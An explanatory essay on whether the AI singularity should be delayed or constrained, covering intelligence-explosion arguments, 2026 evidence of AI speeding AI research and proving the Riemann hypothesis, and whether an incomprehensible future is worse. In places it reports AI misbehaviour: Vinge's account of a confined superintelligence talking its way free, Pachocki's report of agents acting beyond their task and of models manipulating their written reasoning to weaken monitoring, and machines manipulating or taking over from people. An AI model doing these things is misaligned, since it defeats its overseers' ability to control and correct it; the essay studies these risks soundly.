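# Should the AI singularity be delayed or constrained? Catastrophe, incomprehensible futures and the replacement of humanity

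## What is the singularity, and what would it mean to delay or constrain it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machine intelligence far outgrows human intelligence and human affairs can no longer continue as they were. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the word to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled having with John von Neumann. They discussed how technology was changing so fast that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into use in 1983 and spread it with a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular with a 2005 book.

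People use the word "singularity" for at least three different things. Kurzweil's readers usually mean accelerating change, in which technology of every kind improves at an ever faster rate and machine intelligence is one product of the trend. Others mean an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly as each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Vinge is associated with a third meaning, a horizon past which people can no longer predict what will happen. These don't have to occur together. Technology could accelerate for a century without any machine designing its successor, and an intelligence explosion could in principle have results that people had foreseen. Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion to be the core meaning, and most of the argument about delay concerns it.

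### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (often dated to 1965), Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso, which writers often omit when they quote the passage, is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the aims people intend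 it to have.

Chalmers set out the argument in explicit steps so that critics can see which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Three premises lead from AI to AI+ to AI++.

The equivalence premise is that people will build AI. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster.

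According to the extension premise, AI+ will follow soon after AI. Whether it does depends on how people make the first AI. A learning algorithm can be improved and run for longer, but brain emulation is a less promising start because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

The amplification premise, that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, comes from Good himself. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, an AI+ that is 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such rounds multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

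Chalmers attaches the same condition to every premise: "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a matter of will. People might lose interest in building such machines, governments might prevent it by law or force, or the machines might decline to build successors. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though he doubted that active prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent a singularity, because a foreign power might then reach one first.

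A policy of delay is a motivational defeater that people adopt on purpose. Chalmers's argument is about what machines and their makers could do, so a society that accepts every premise may still decide to stop them.

### The objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. An intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs far better evidence than its advocates have given.

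Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, only by adding labour and capital as the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones will not remove it. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster.

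Diminishing returns can limit self-improvement even if they aren't steep. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a machine can improve itself forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence. Chalmers had already considered a similar sequence, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, which levels off about a fifth above its starting point. His response was that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results, as between Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad answers, more convincingly, that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

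Later work gives believers in the singularity a reply. Ideas do get harder to find, but in a feedback loop research effort grows too, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with the number of human researchers and the stock of computer hardware held fixed. In the model, AI must improve in both capability, meaning the share of AI research tasks it can do, and efficiency, meaning how much research it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. If capability lags, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, which is Thorstad's bottleneck. If efficiency lags, the same hardware is spread more thinly as AI takes on more tasks.

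Tadepalli estimates how many times AI capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates only if both numbers exceed one. Estimates from recent data are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations across these ranges, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. The calculation already includes diminishing returns, so they do not rule out an explosion. But the efficiency estimate is barely above one, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments. Such a shortage could prevent an explosion even where the simulations produce one.

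Thorstad also cites physical limits, which count against one version of the idea more than the others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), starts from the equation that many modellers use, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is AI capability and k is a constant. Capability grows exponentially if r equals 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if r is greater than 1. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

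Ord points out that in practice AI improves in rounds, each of which takes time to design, train and test a new system. If rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum length, capability never reaches infinity, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. It might also level off, but many orders of magnitude above where it began, so the people living through it would still experience an explosion.

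Thorstad also noted that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings, and challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. Chess ratings are questionable evidence because they are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now has a candidate measure. It tracks the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. According to the figures Tadepalli uses, that length has doubled every four to seven months. This meets part of Thorstad's challenge, but the tasks are mostly in software and research, so the trend does not show that general intelligence grows at that rate.

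### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI now solves open problems in mathematics and does part of the work of building its own successors. In August OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published ten machine-checked results on problems that had been open for at least a decade (TechCentral, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, 2026). The clearest signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and credited about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's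 judgement. At OpenAI, a measure of how badly new models predict unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). If such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), but Tadepalli's estimates are a reason for caution about whether it will compound.

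Some executives say the singularity has already begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk said the same that month, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity in the "foothills" in May. Asked whether the moment had come, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied, "No, and nor does Altman", pointing out that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. A year before the podcast, Altman wrote more carefully of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Shivam quotes in *AI singularity explained*.

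Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. If it means accelerating change, the 2026 measurements support Altman. If it means an intelligence explosion, they show a loop that speeds up research, but not whether it could sustain itself without more people and hardware. Most of the sceptics spoke in July and August, before METR and OpenAI published their figures, so their claims about self-improvement now carry less weight. If it means a horizon, it would be hard to recognise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything still looks the same to the traveller after the point of no return. The transition itself, which would leave machines far ahead of people and human affairs unable to go on as before, has not happened.

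### Delay, constraint and whose lives count

In this debate, delay means any policy that makes superintelligence arrive later than it otherwise would. Pacing is a mild form, in which developers keep improving AI capabilities but do so more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. A ban is a stronger form that forbids a kind of AI, or a way of building it, for a fixed term, until some condition holds, or permanently.

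A constraint limits what advanced AI can do or is allowed to do, whether or not it changes when that AI arrives. Examples include a rule that an AI may answer questions but must have no goals of its own, and a rule that a human must approve its decisions. Chalmers observed that some constraints would also slow development, so delay and constraint overlap in practice. Ord's list of possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement includes both: human control over the process, a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on particular approaches.

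Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by its effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. An impersonal view counts the value of all possible future lives, including those that will exist only if people make a certain choice.

Suppose that waiting twenty years would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that superintelligence would bring cures for most fatal diseases. On a person-affecting view, the lower risk benefits people now living, but many of them would die while waiting, from diseases that superintelligence would have cured. An impersonal view also counts all the future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. There could be so many of them that the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths caused by waiting. Two people can therefore agree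 on all the facts about AI and still disagree about whether to wait.

Three things have to be weighed, and one is survival. An existential catastrophe would mean human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, and people have feared it both from building ultraintelligent machines and from failing to build them. Good opened his paper by asserting that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 note, which appears in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines taking over.

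Reaching superintelligence sooner also has benefits. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances among the possible gains. Each year of delay also adds another year of what can be called the background hazard, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe in a world without superintelligence.

The last is a comprehensible future, one whose events, causes and values humans can still broadly predict, explain and judge. It is separate from the other two because people might live long, comfortable lives among superintelligent machines without understanding why anything in their world happens.

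## Would the world after a singularity be beyond human understanding?

The idea that people could not understand the world after a singularity comes mainly from Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

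### Why Vinge expected old models to fail

Vinge wrote that animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a new trait is tested only by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can imagine what would happen if they tried something and discard bad ideas before acting, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

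Vinge also used the comparison with animals to criticize Good, whose argument he otherwise accepted. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought the step from humans to strongly superhuman minds might be as profound as the step from dogs to humans. Such minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem.

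Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit human ideas of good and evil, which in his view assume separate minds that change little and share little information. But he didn't expect ethics to vanish altogether. He thought one principle that might survive was a rule he credited to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

Some of Vinge's evidence came from his work as a science fiction writer. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now met "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer the present.

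### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen, for instance if computer hardware stopped improving or if machines could not think. But he thought it would come if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a society that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He expected progress towards the singularity to continue even if every government feared the result.

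He also rejected two ways of constraining a superhuman machine. One was confinement, in which people examine the machine's results but give it little access to the outside world. Vinge asked readers to imagine being a prisoner at home, with masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for two years in about a minute of the masters' time, and would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The other was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous, unrestricted machines.

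This is all reasoning about incentives, and Vinge gave no examples of countries that had tried restraint and failed. His argument also allows that people could affect when the transition comes and what form it takes. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and said that people were still free to establish its initial conditions.

### The debate of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's claims. He invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and the argument moved to an open email list for two weeks. Eight of the commentators later republished their contributions as a book chapter with a similar title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Vinge noticed that people outside the debate usually doubted that machines could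 ever match humans. These critics mostly accepted that machines could, but disputed the claim that nobody could know what came next.

Hanson criticized the analogy with animals, taking Vinge to mean that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. According to Hanson, goldfish fail to understand humans because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can. He argued that a creature with general language and a developed science of minds should be able to understand the outline of a much more capable mind, and that if the best account of such a mind needed new concepts, somebody could explain them. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point at which foresight suddenly becomes impossible.

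Nick Bostrom thought that people could predict some things about a world after a singularity. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If many superintelligences competed, he thought, economic rationality would govern some of their behaviour. He also suggested using a superintelligence's values to predict what it would do. He reasoned that people will build the first one and can influence its values, and that a sufficiently powerful agent will reshape the world to suit its values, so anyone who knows those values knows roughly what the world will become. Bostrom admitted that this method fails if the builders make a serious mistake and the machine acquires values they did not intend.

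The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics allow some predictions about the world after a singularity. A prediction only has to give some outcomes a higher probability than others, he pointed out, and physics rules many outcomes out. As far as anyone knows, no intelligence can send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People could therefore learn a good deal more about the limits on a superintelligence without knowing how it works. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about its society or politics.

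In the email discussion of these points (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney used the animal comparison to argue against Vinge. Insects do not understand people, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that works quite well around people. Butterflies avoid humans as they avoid other large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. Even if people were like insects to a superhuman mind, they might still predict the parts of its behaviour that mattered to them. Finney thought that Hanson's arguments about which kinds of mind would survive and multiply under selection could be predictions of this sort.

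In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the stronger view that such minds would be unknowable. He had also come to find a more modest possibility plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

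By the end of the discussion, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. The complaint is fair, because how well people understand the future is a matter of degree, and several earlier generations have faced a future they understood less well than the past. But the critics also predicted little. A person can know that nothing travels faster than light and that competing agents respond to costs, and still have no idea what daily life would be like or who would be in charge.

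### Predicting, explaining and judging

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. People can fail to understand a future because they cannot predict what will happen, explain how it works, or judge whether it is good. Vinge's 1993 paper describes all three failures. Its image of an opaque wall is about prediction, its example of a dog that never reaches a human insight and so cannot explain what humans do is about explanation, and its claim that good and evil no longer apply is about judgement. Bostrom, Finney and Nielsen replied mainly about prediction, and Hanson mainly about explanation.

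Chess shows that someone can predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a weak player watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess that the next move will be the one that looks best to a weak player, whether Kasparov or his opponent is to move, but can still be fairly confident that Kasparov will win. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that the programmers of a superhuman chess engine must give up predicting its exact moves, even as they grow more confident that it will win.

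A novice who watches such a game can therefore predict the result but not explain it. The novice can also judge whether the result is good. For example, a novice who has bet on the engine knows that its victory is good news without understanding the moves.

This only works because the novice knows what the engine is built to do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict where the car will end up, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. If he were wrong about what his friend wanted, his friend's skill would only take him to the wrong place more efficiently. Bostrom's method of predicting a future from its builders' values likewise depends on being right about those values.

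### What mathematicians could learn from AI's proofs

Mathematics in 2026 offers a limited test, because AI has solved problems there that people could state but not solve. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge made a related conjecture that after a singularity, machines might attain any goal that humans can state and whose success they can objectively measure. He accepted Nielsen's point that some clearly stated goals are impossible. Today's systems do not have superintelligence that spans nearly every field, so they can test only a modest version of Vinge's thesis.

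The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. But a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

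Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of unreadable code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

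Mathematicians can nevertheless be confident that the proof is right. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic and rejects any that does not follow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the nonprofit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof.

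This kind of check lets a reader be certain that a conclusion follows without knowing why. For most of the history of mathematics, nobody could check a proof without following its reasoning. The kernel confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. That is much easier than reading the proof, though it requires understanding the hypothesis.

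Explanation has started to catch up. Alpöge predicted that others would soon simplify the argument, and within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to do it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they produced one version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later. With help from three AI systems, he is also writing an account of the ideas for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The account still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

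Experts can already state one of the central ideas. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are systems of functions that behave in some ways like ordinary numbers. Stepanov's argument for it uses multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, describes imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to X, the length of the chain should be the square root of X. Specialists are in a better position than a dog observing human affairs, because they can see what the idea is for and which older idea it replaces, even before anyone has digested the whole proof.

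An earlier result was easier to understand. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone to the full one. When researchers analysed that proof, they found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that it used things "people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance he thought the November proof was completely different. The two proofs addressed closely related questions and came six weeks apart, yet experts found one easier to understand than the other, for reasons that have little to do with how hard the theorems were for people to prove.

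On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model liquids and gases. They showed that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. This time they wrote a 79-page paper as well as checkable code, so other mathematicians can read the argument in the usual way.

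Work on the same equations shows that companies, as well as machines, can keep people from understanding a result. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao described how AI might damage a field, five days before a similar dispute began over OpenAI's earlier solution to a Navier–Stokes problem. In his scenario, which eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises, a company runs a vast automated search and keeps the process private. It technically solves the problem but adds almost nothing to mathematics. The remedy in that case is for the company to disclose its process, and people would not need to be more intelligent to benefit.

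Still, the backlog is real. AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) describes mathematicians with thousands of pages of proofs to check. OpenAI released 722 papers in a single month and has retracted some because of mistakes. A mathematician with 45 years in the field, writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), worries that understanding could vanish now that a machine can supply solutions and proofs without it. Human work can also be slow to absorb, although one person cannot write hundreds of long drafts. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft on the Riemann hypothesis of about 900 pages without AI, and other mathematicians, who first saw it months ago, are still working through it.

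Hanson's prediction that somebody could explain the new concepts looks right so far, but AI now does much of the explaining, a complication he did not discuss. When Claude shortens a Lean proof, Lean's kernel can confirm that the shorter version proves the same theorem. It can't check whether a plain English account captures why the theorem is true, so readers have to work that out for themselves.

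### How well people understand the machines

People can study a finished proof for as long as they like, but the systems that produce the proofs are harder to explain. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a huge number of times, then must study the resulting system much as neuroscientists study a brain. They can find small mechanisms inside it, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Pachocki adds that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems improve, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the systems are.

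In about 2017, OpenAI's researchers began to rely on the broad prediction that AI trained with more computing power becomes more intelligent, and it has held since. This resembles the novice's confidence that the engine will win, but people are less sure of an AI system's goal than of the engine's, so the prediction gives them little idea of what a given system will do. Developers train AI to follow certain values, but according to Pachocki they have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a system extends what it learned in training to new situations. He cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

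For now, researchers can often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. OpenAI has made this its main way of checking how its models behave in new situations. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning out. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. That conclusion is awkward for OpenAI, though an AI company might gain from making its product sound mysterious.

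### Which failure the evidence supports

The evidence from 2026 is strongest for a failure of explanation. People now rely on results that nobody can yet fully explain, from systems whose workings nobody can fully describe. In mathematics this looks like a delay in understanding, which people can shorten with effort and with help from AI. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how fast new results arrive, and they now arrive faster than people can digest them. Partial understanding is not entirely new. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan remarked that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. But a team of people did understand the aircraft, each member knowing a part, whereas some parts of the Riemann proof had no such team at first.

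Mathematicians were right that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but forecasters were wrong by nine years about when it would be proved. People predict well when they know the goal and the rules, as in chess, and badly when they predict timing or how AI agents will behave in unfamiliar situations. This supports the mild claim to which Vinge retreated in 1998, but not the idea of an opaque wall, because Nielsen's physical limits apply to any machine and people can still estimate probabilities for much of the rest.

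There is little evidence that people are losing the ability to judge. Tao could say, without seeing an AI-made solution, what would make one nearly worthless to mathematics, and the CNA writer could say what might be lost. Vinge's claim that good and evil would no longer apply is a conjecture about minds that merge and divide at will. Judgement could still fail indirectly. People judge a plan by its likely effects, so if they can neither follow a machine's reasoning nor be sure of its goals, they may know what a good outcome would be but be unable to tell whether they are getting one.

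## Would a good future be worse because people could not understand it?

We can imagine two futures in which superintelligent machines run most of the economy and people live equally long, healthy and happy lives. In one, people know roughly what the machines are working on and why a new medicine helps, and they can say whether they approve. In the other, nobody can work out how or why these good things happen. It isn't obvious that either future is better.

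The answer depends partly on what counts as welfare. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself will value the two futures equally. Someone who thinks understanding the world is part of living well will say the second future cannot match the first unless something else, perhaps more pleasure, makes up for the loss. The comparison therefore tests the value of understanding only if "welfare" means something narrower, such as health, comfort and happiness.

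### What understanding is useful for

People who understand a system can notice and correct its mistakes. This ability has no value in the thought experiment, because by assumption people do equally well without it, but nobody choosing between real futures can be sure of that. People in the second future would know only that things had gone well so far, and they would have the same evidence the day before a hidden fault caused a disaster. People may also want to change course because their wishes have changed, and to do so they need some idea of what each option would lead to.

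Consent is another reason. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing much biology, but has to know roughly what the surgeon intends, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. People in the second future could not know these things about any large decision. Their agreement might also be worth little, because Chalmers points out that a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what to tell people to get what it wanted.

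These reasons show that a future people can follow is safer than one they cannot, other things being equal, but not that it would still be better if both were certain to go well.

### Whether understanding matters for its own sake

One argument for preferring a future people can understand concerns autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life. L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) describes the usual account of how a responsible person makes a big decision. They consider what the world might be like after each possible act, estimate how likely each result is, and weigh the results by what they care about. In the second future, nobody could do this for anything the machines affect. People might have more options than anyone has today, but they would have almost no idea what each one would lead to.

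A second argument is about meaning. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that AI has gone well and the world has become "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review with the same title, explains that this goes well beyond the loss of jobs. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit knowledge into their brains, so even self-improvement would take no effort.

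Some philosophers think such a life would lack something. In Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that produces value, but people in Bostrom's world would have no value left to produce. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good things around them, and asks why that should not be enough.

If he is right, understanding matters more in such a world than it does now. Today a person can do good without understanding much, for instance by carrying boxes at a food bank. Someone who can only appreciate good things, and not help bring them about, has to understand at least part of what makes them good. A person can hardly appreciate a just decision without knowing what was at stake, though they can enjoy a piece of music without knowing any theory.

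But some sources of meaning don't require people to understand what the machines are doing. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several that Bostrom considers, including honouring the traditions of one's elders and receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs that particular person to do something. Bostrom also suggests "artificial purpose", in which an AI sets people absorbing challenges. All of these could exist in the second future, so life there need not be empty. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a shortage of meaning against an abundance of pleasure. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say how much worse the second future would be.

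### The objection that people already live this way

Most people can't explain how their phone works, how a vaccine is made or why interest rates rise, and their lives do not seem much worse for it. If that ignorance is harmless, understanding even less in the future might be harmless too.

People can use a phone or fly on a Boeing 747 without understanding it because other people collectively do. They can ask an expert, compare the answer with another expert's, and rely on journalists, courts and rival companies to expose mistakes. In the second future no human could be such an expert, so how people manage without understanding technology today shows little about how they would manage then.

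A better version of the objection is that for thousands of years people had friendships, beliefs and projects that mattered to them, though nobody understood why epidemics spread or harvests failed. So a worthwhile life can't require being able to explain how the world works. This weakens the argument from meaning more than the argument from autonomy, because an epidemic has no aims, while people in the second future would live under decisions that something had made about them for reasons they could not examine.

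Another objection is that our ancestors could not have understood our world either. A reviewer of Nicholas Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* gives the example of an eighteenth-century thinker who foresees modern computers. The reviewer suggests that, by Agar's reasoning, this thinker could have condemned them as a radical enhancement of human intellect. Few people now would agree with that judgment.

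This objection succeeds, but only against the idea that a future must be comprehensible to people today. The modern world is tolerable because the people who live in it can broadly follow it, even if an eighteenth-century visitor could not. So people could keep a future comprehensible to its inhabitants either by keeping the world simple enough for human minds as they are or by improving those minds.

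### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar, a philosopher, accepts what he calls moderate enhancement, which raises human abilities to levels within or close to what people can already reach. He rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond those levels. People would presumably need radical enhancement to keep up with a superintelligence.

Agar's main worry is "transformative change", which McBain (2014) explains as a change in someone's mind or body that both causes and justifies a large shift in how they value their own experiences, beliefs and achievements. His favourite example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people" who feel no emotion and want only to convert everyone else. According to Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (2017), Agar claims that a human would make a mistake by becoming a pod person,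 because human values are relative to the species and give humans a reason to protect what they care about now. He does not claim that being a pod person is bad in itself; pod people are content and glad to have lost their troubling emotions.

Agar also argues that enhancement can destroy the goods internal to an activity. A brain implant with the power of Deep Blue would help a chess player win prize money and fame. But the player would miss the years of gradual improvement that Kasparov went through, and Agar thinks much of the value of chess lies in that improvement. He believes people can imagine themselves doing what a human champion does, even one far better than they are, but not performing feats well outside the human range.

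Agar's most troubling examples are about couples. If one partner becomes vastly more intelligent, that partner may find their shared activities boring, and the relationship may become like one between an adult and a child. If both become more intelligent, their interests may develop in different directions. Each partner might sincerely intend to preserve the relationship before the change, but Agar expects that intention to weaken afterwards, so that people become alienated from their own past. Someone might seek enhancement to keep understanding the world with a partner, and then stop caring about that partner.

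Davies thinks Agar is right to worry but wrong to base the argument on belonging to the human species. He gives the example of a young radical who fears turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would still be human, but she has a reason to resist the change because it would destroy what matters to her personally. Davies concludes that Agar's argument should make many people hesitate before radical cognitive enhancement. It has less force for people who do not regard their relationships as part of who they are, or who would accept losing them for what enhancement offers.

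Davies connects this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people should have some bias towards valuable things that already exist. On this view, there is a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue even to make a slightly better one, though a large enough gain could outweigh it. Even a weak bias could decide between two futures of equal welfare. It would favour the comprehensible one if people now cherish understanding, or if losing it would also mean losing other things they cherish, such as their relationships.

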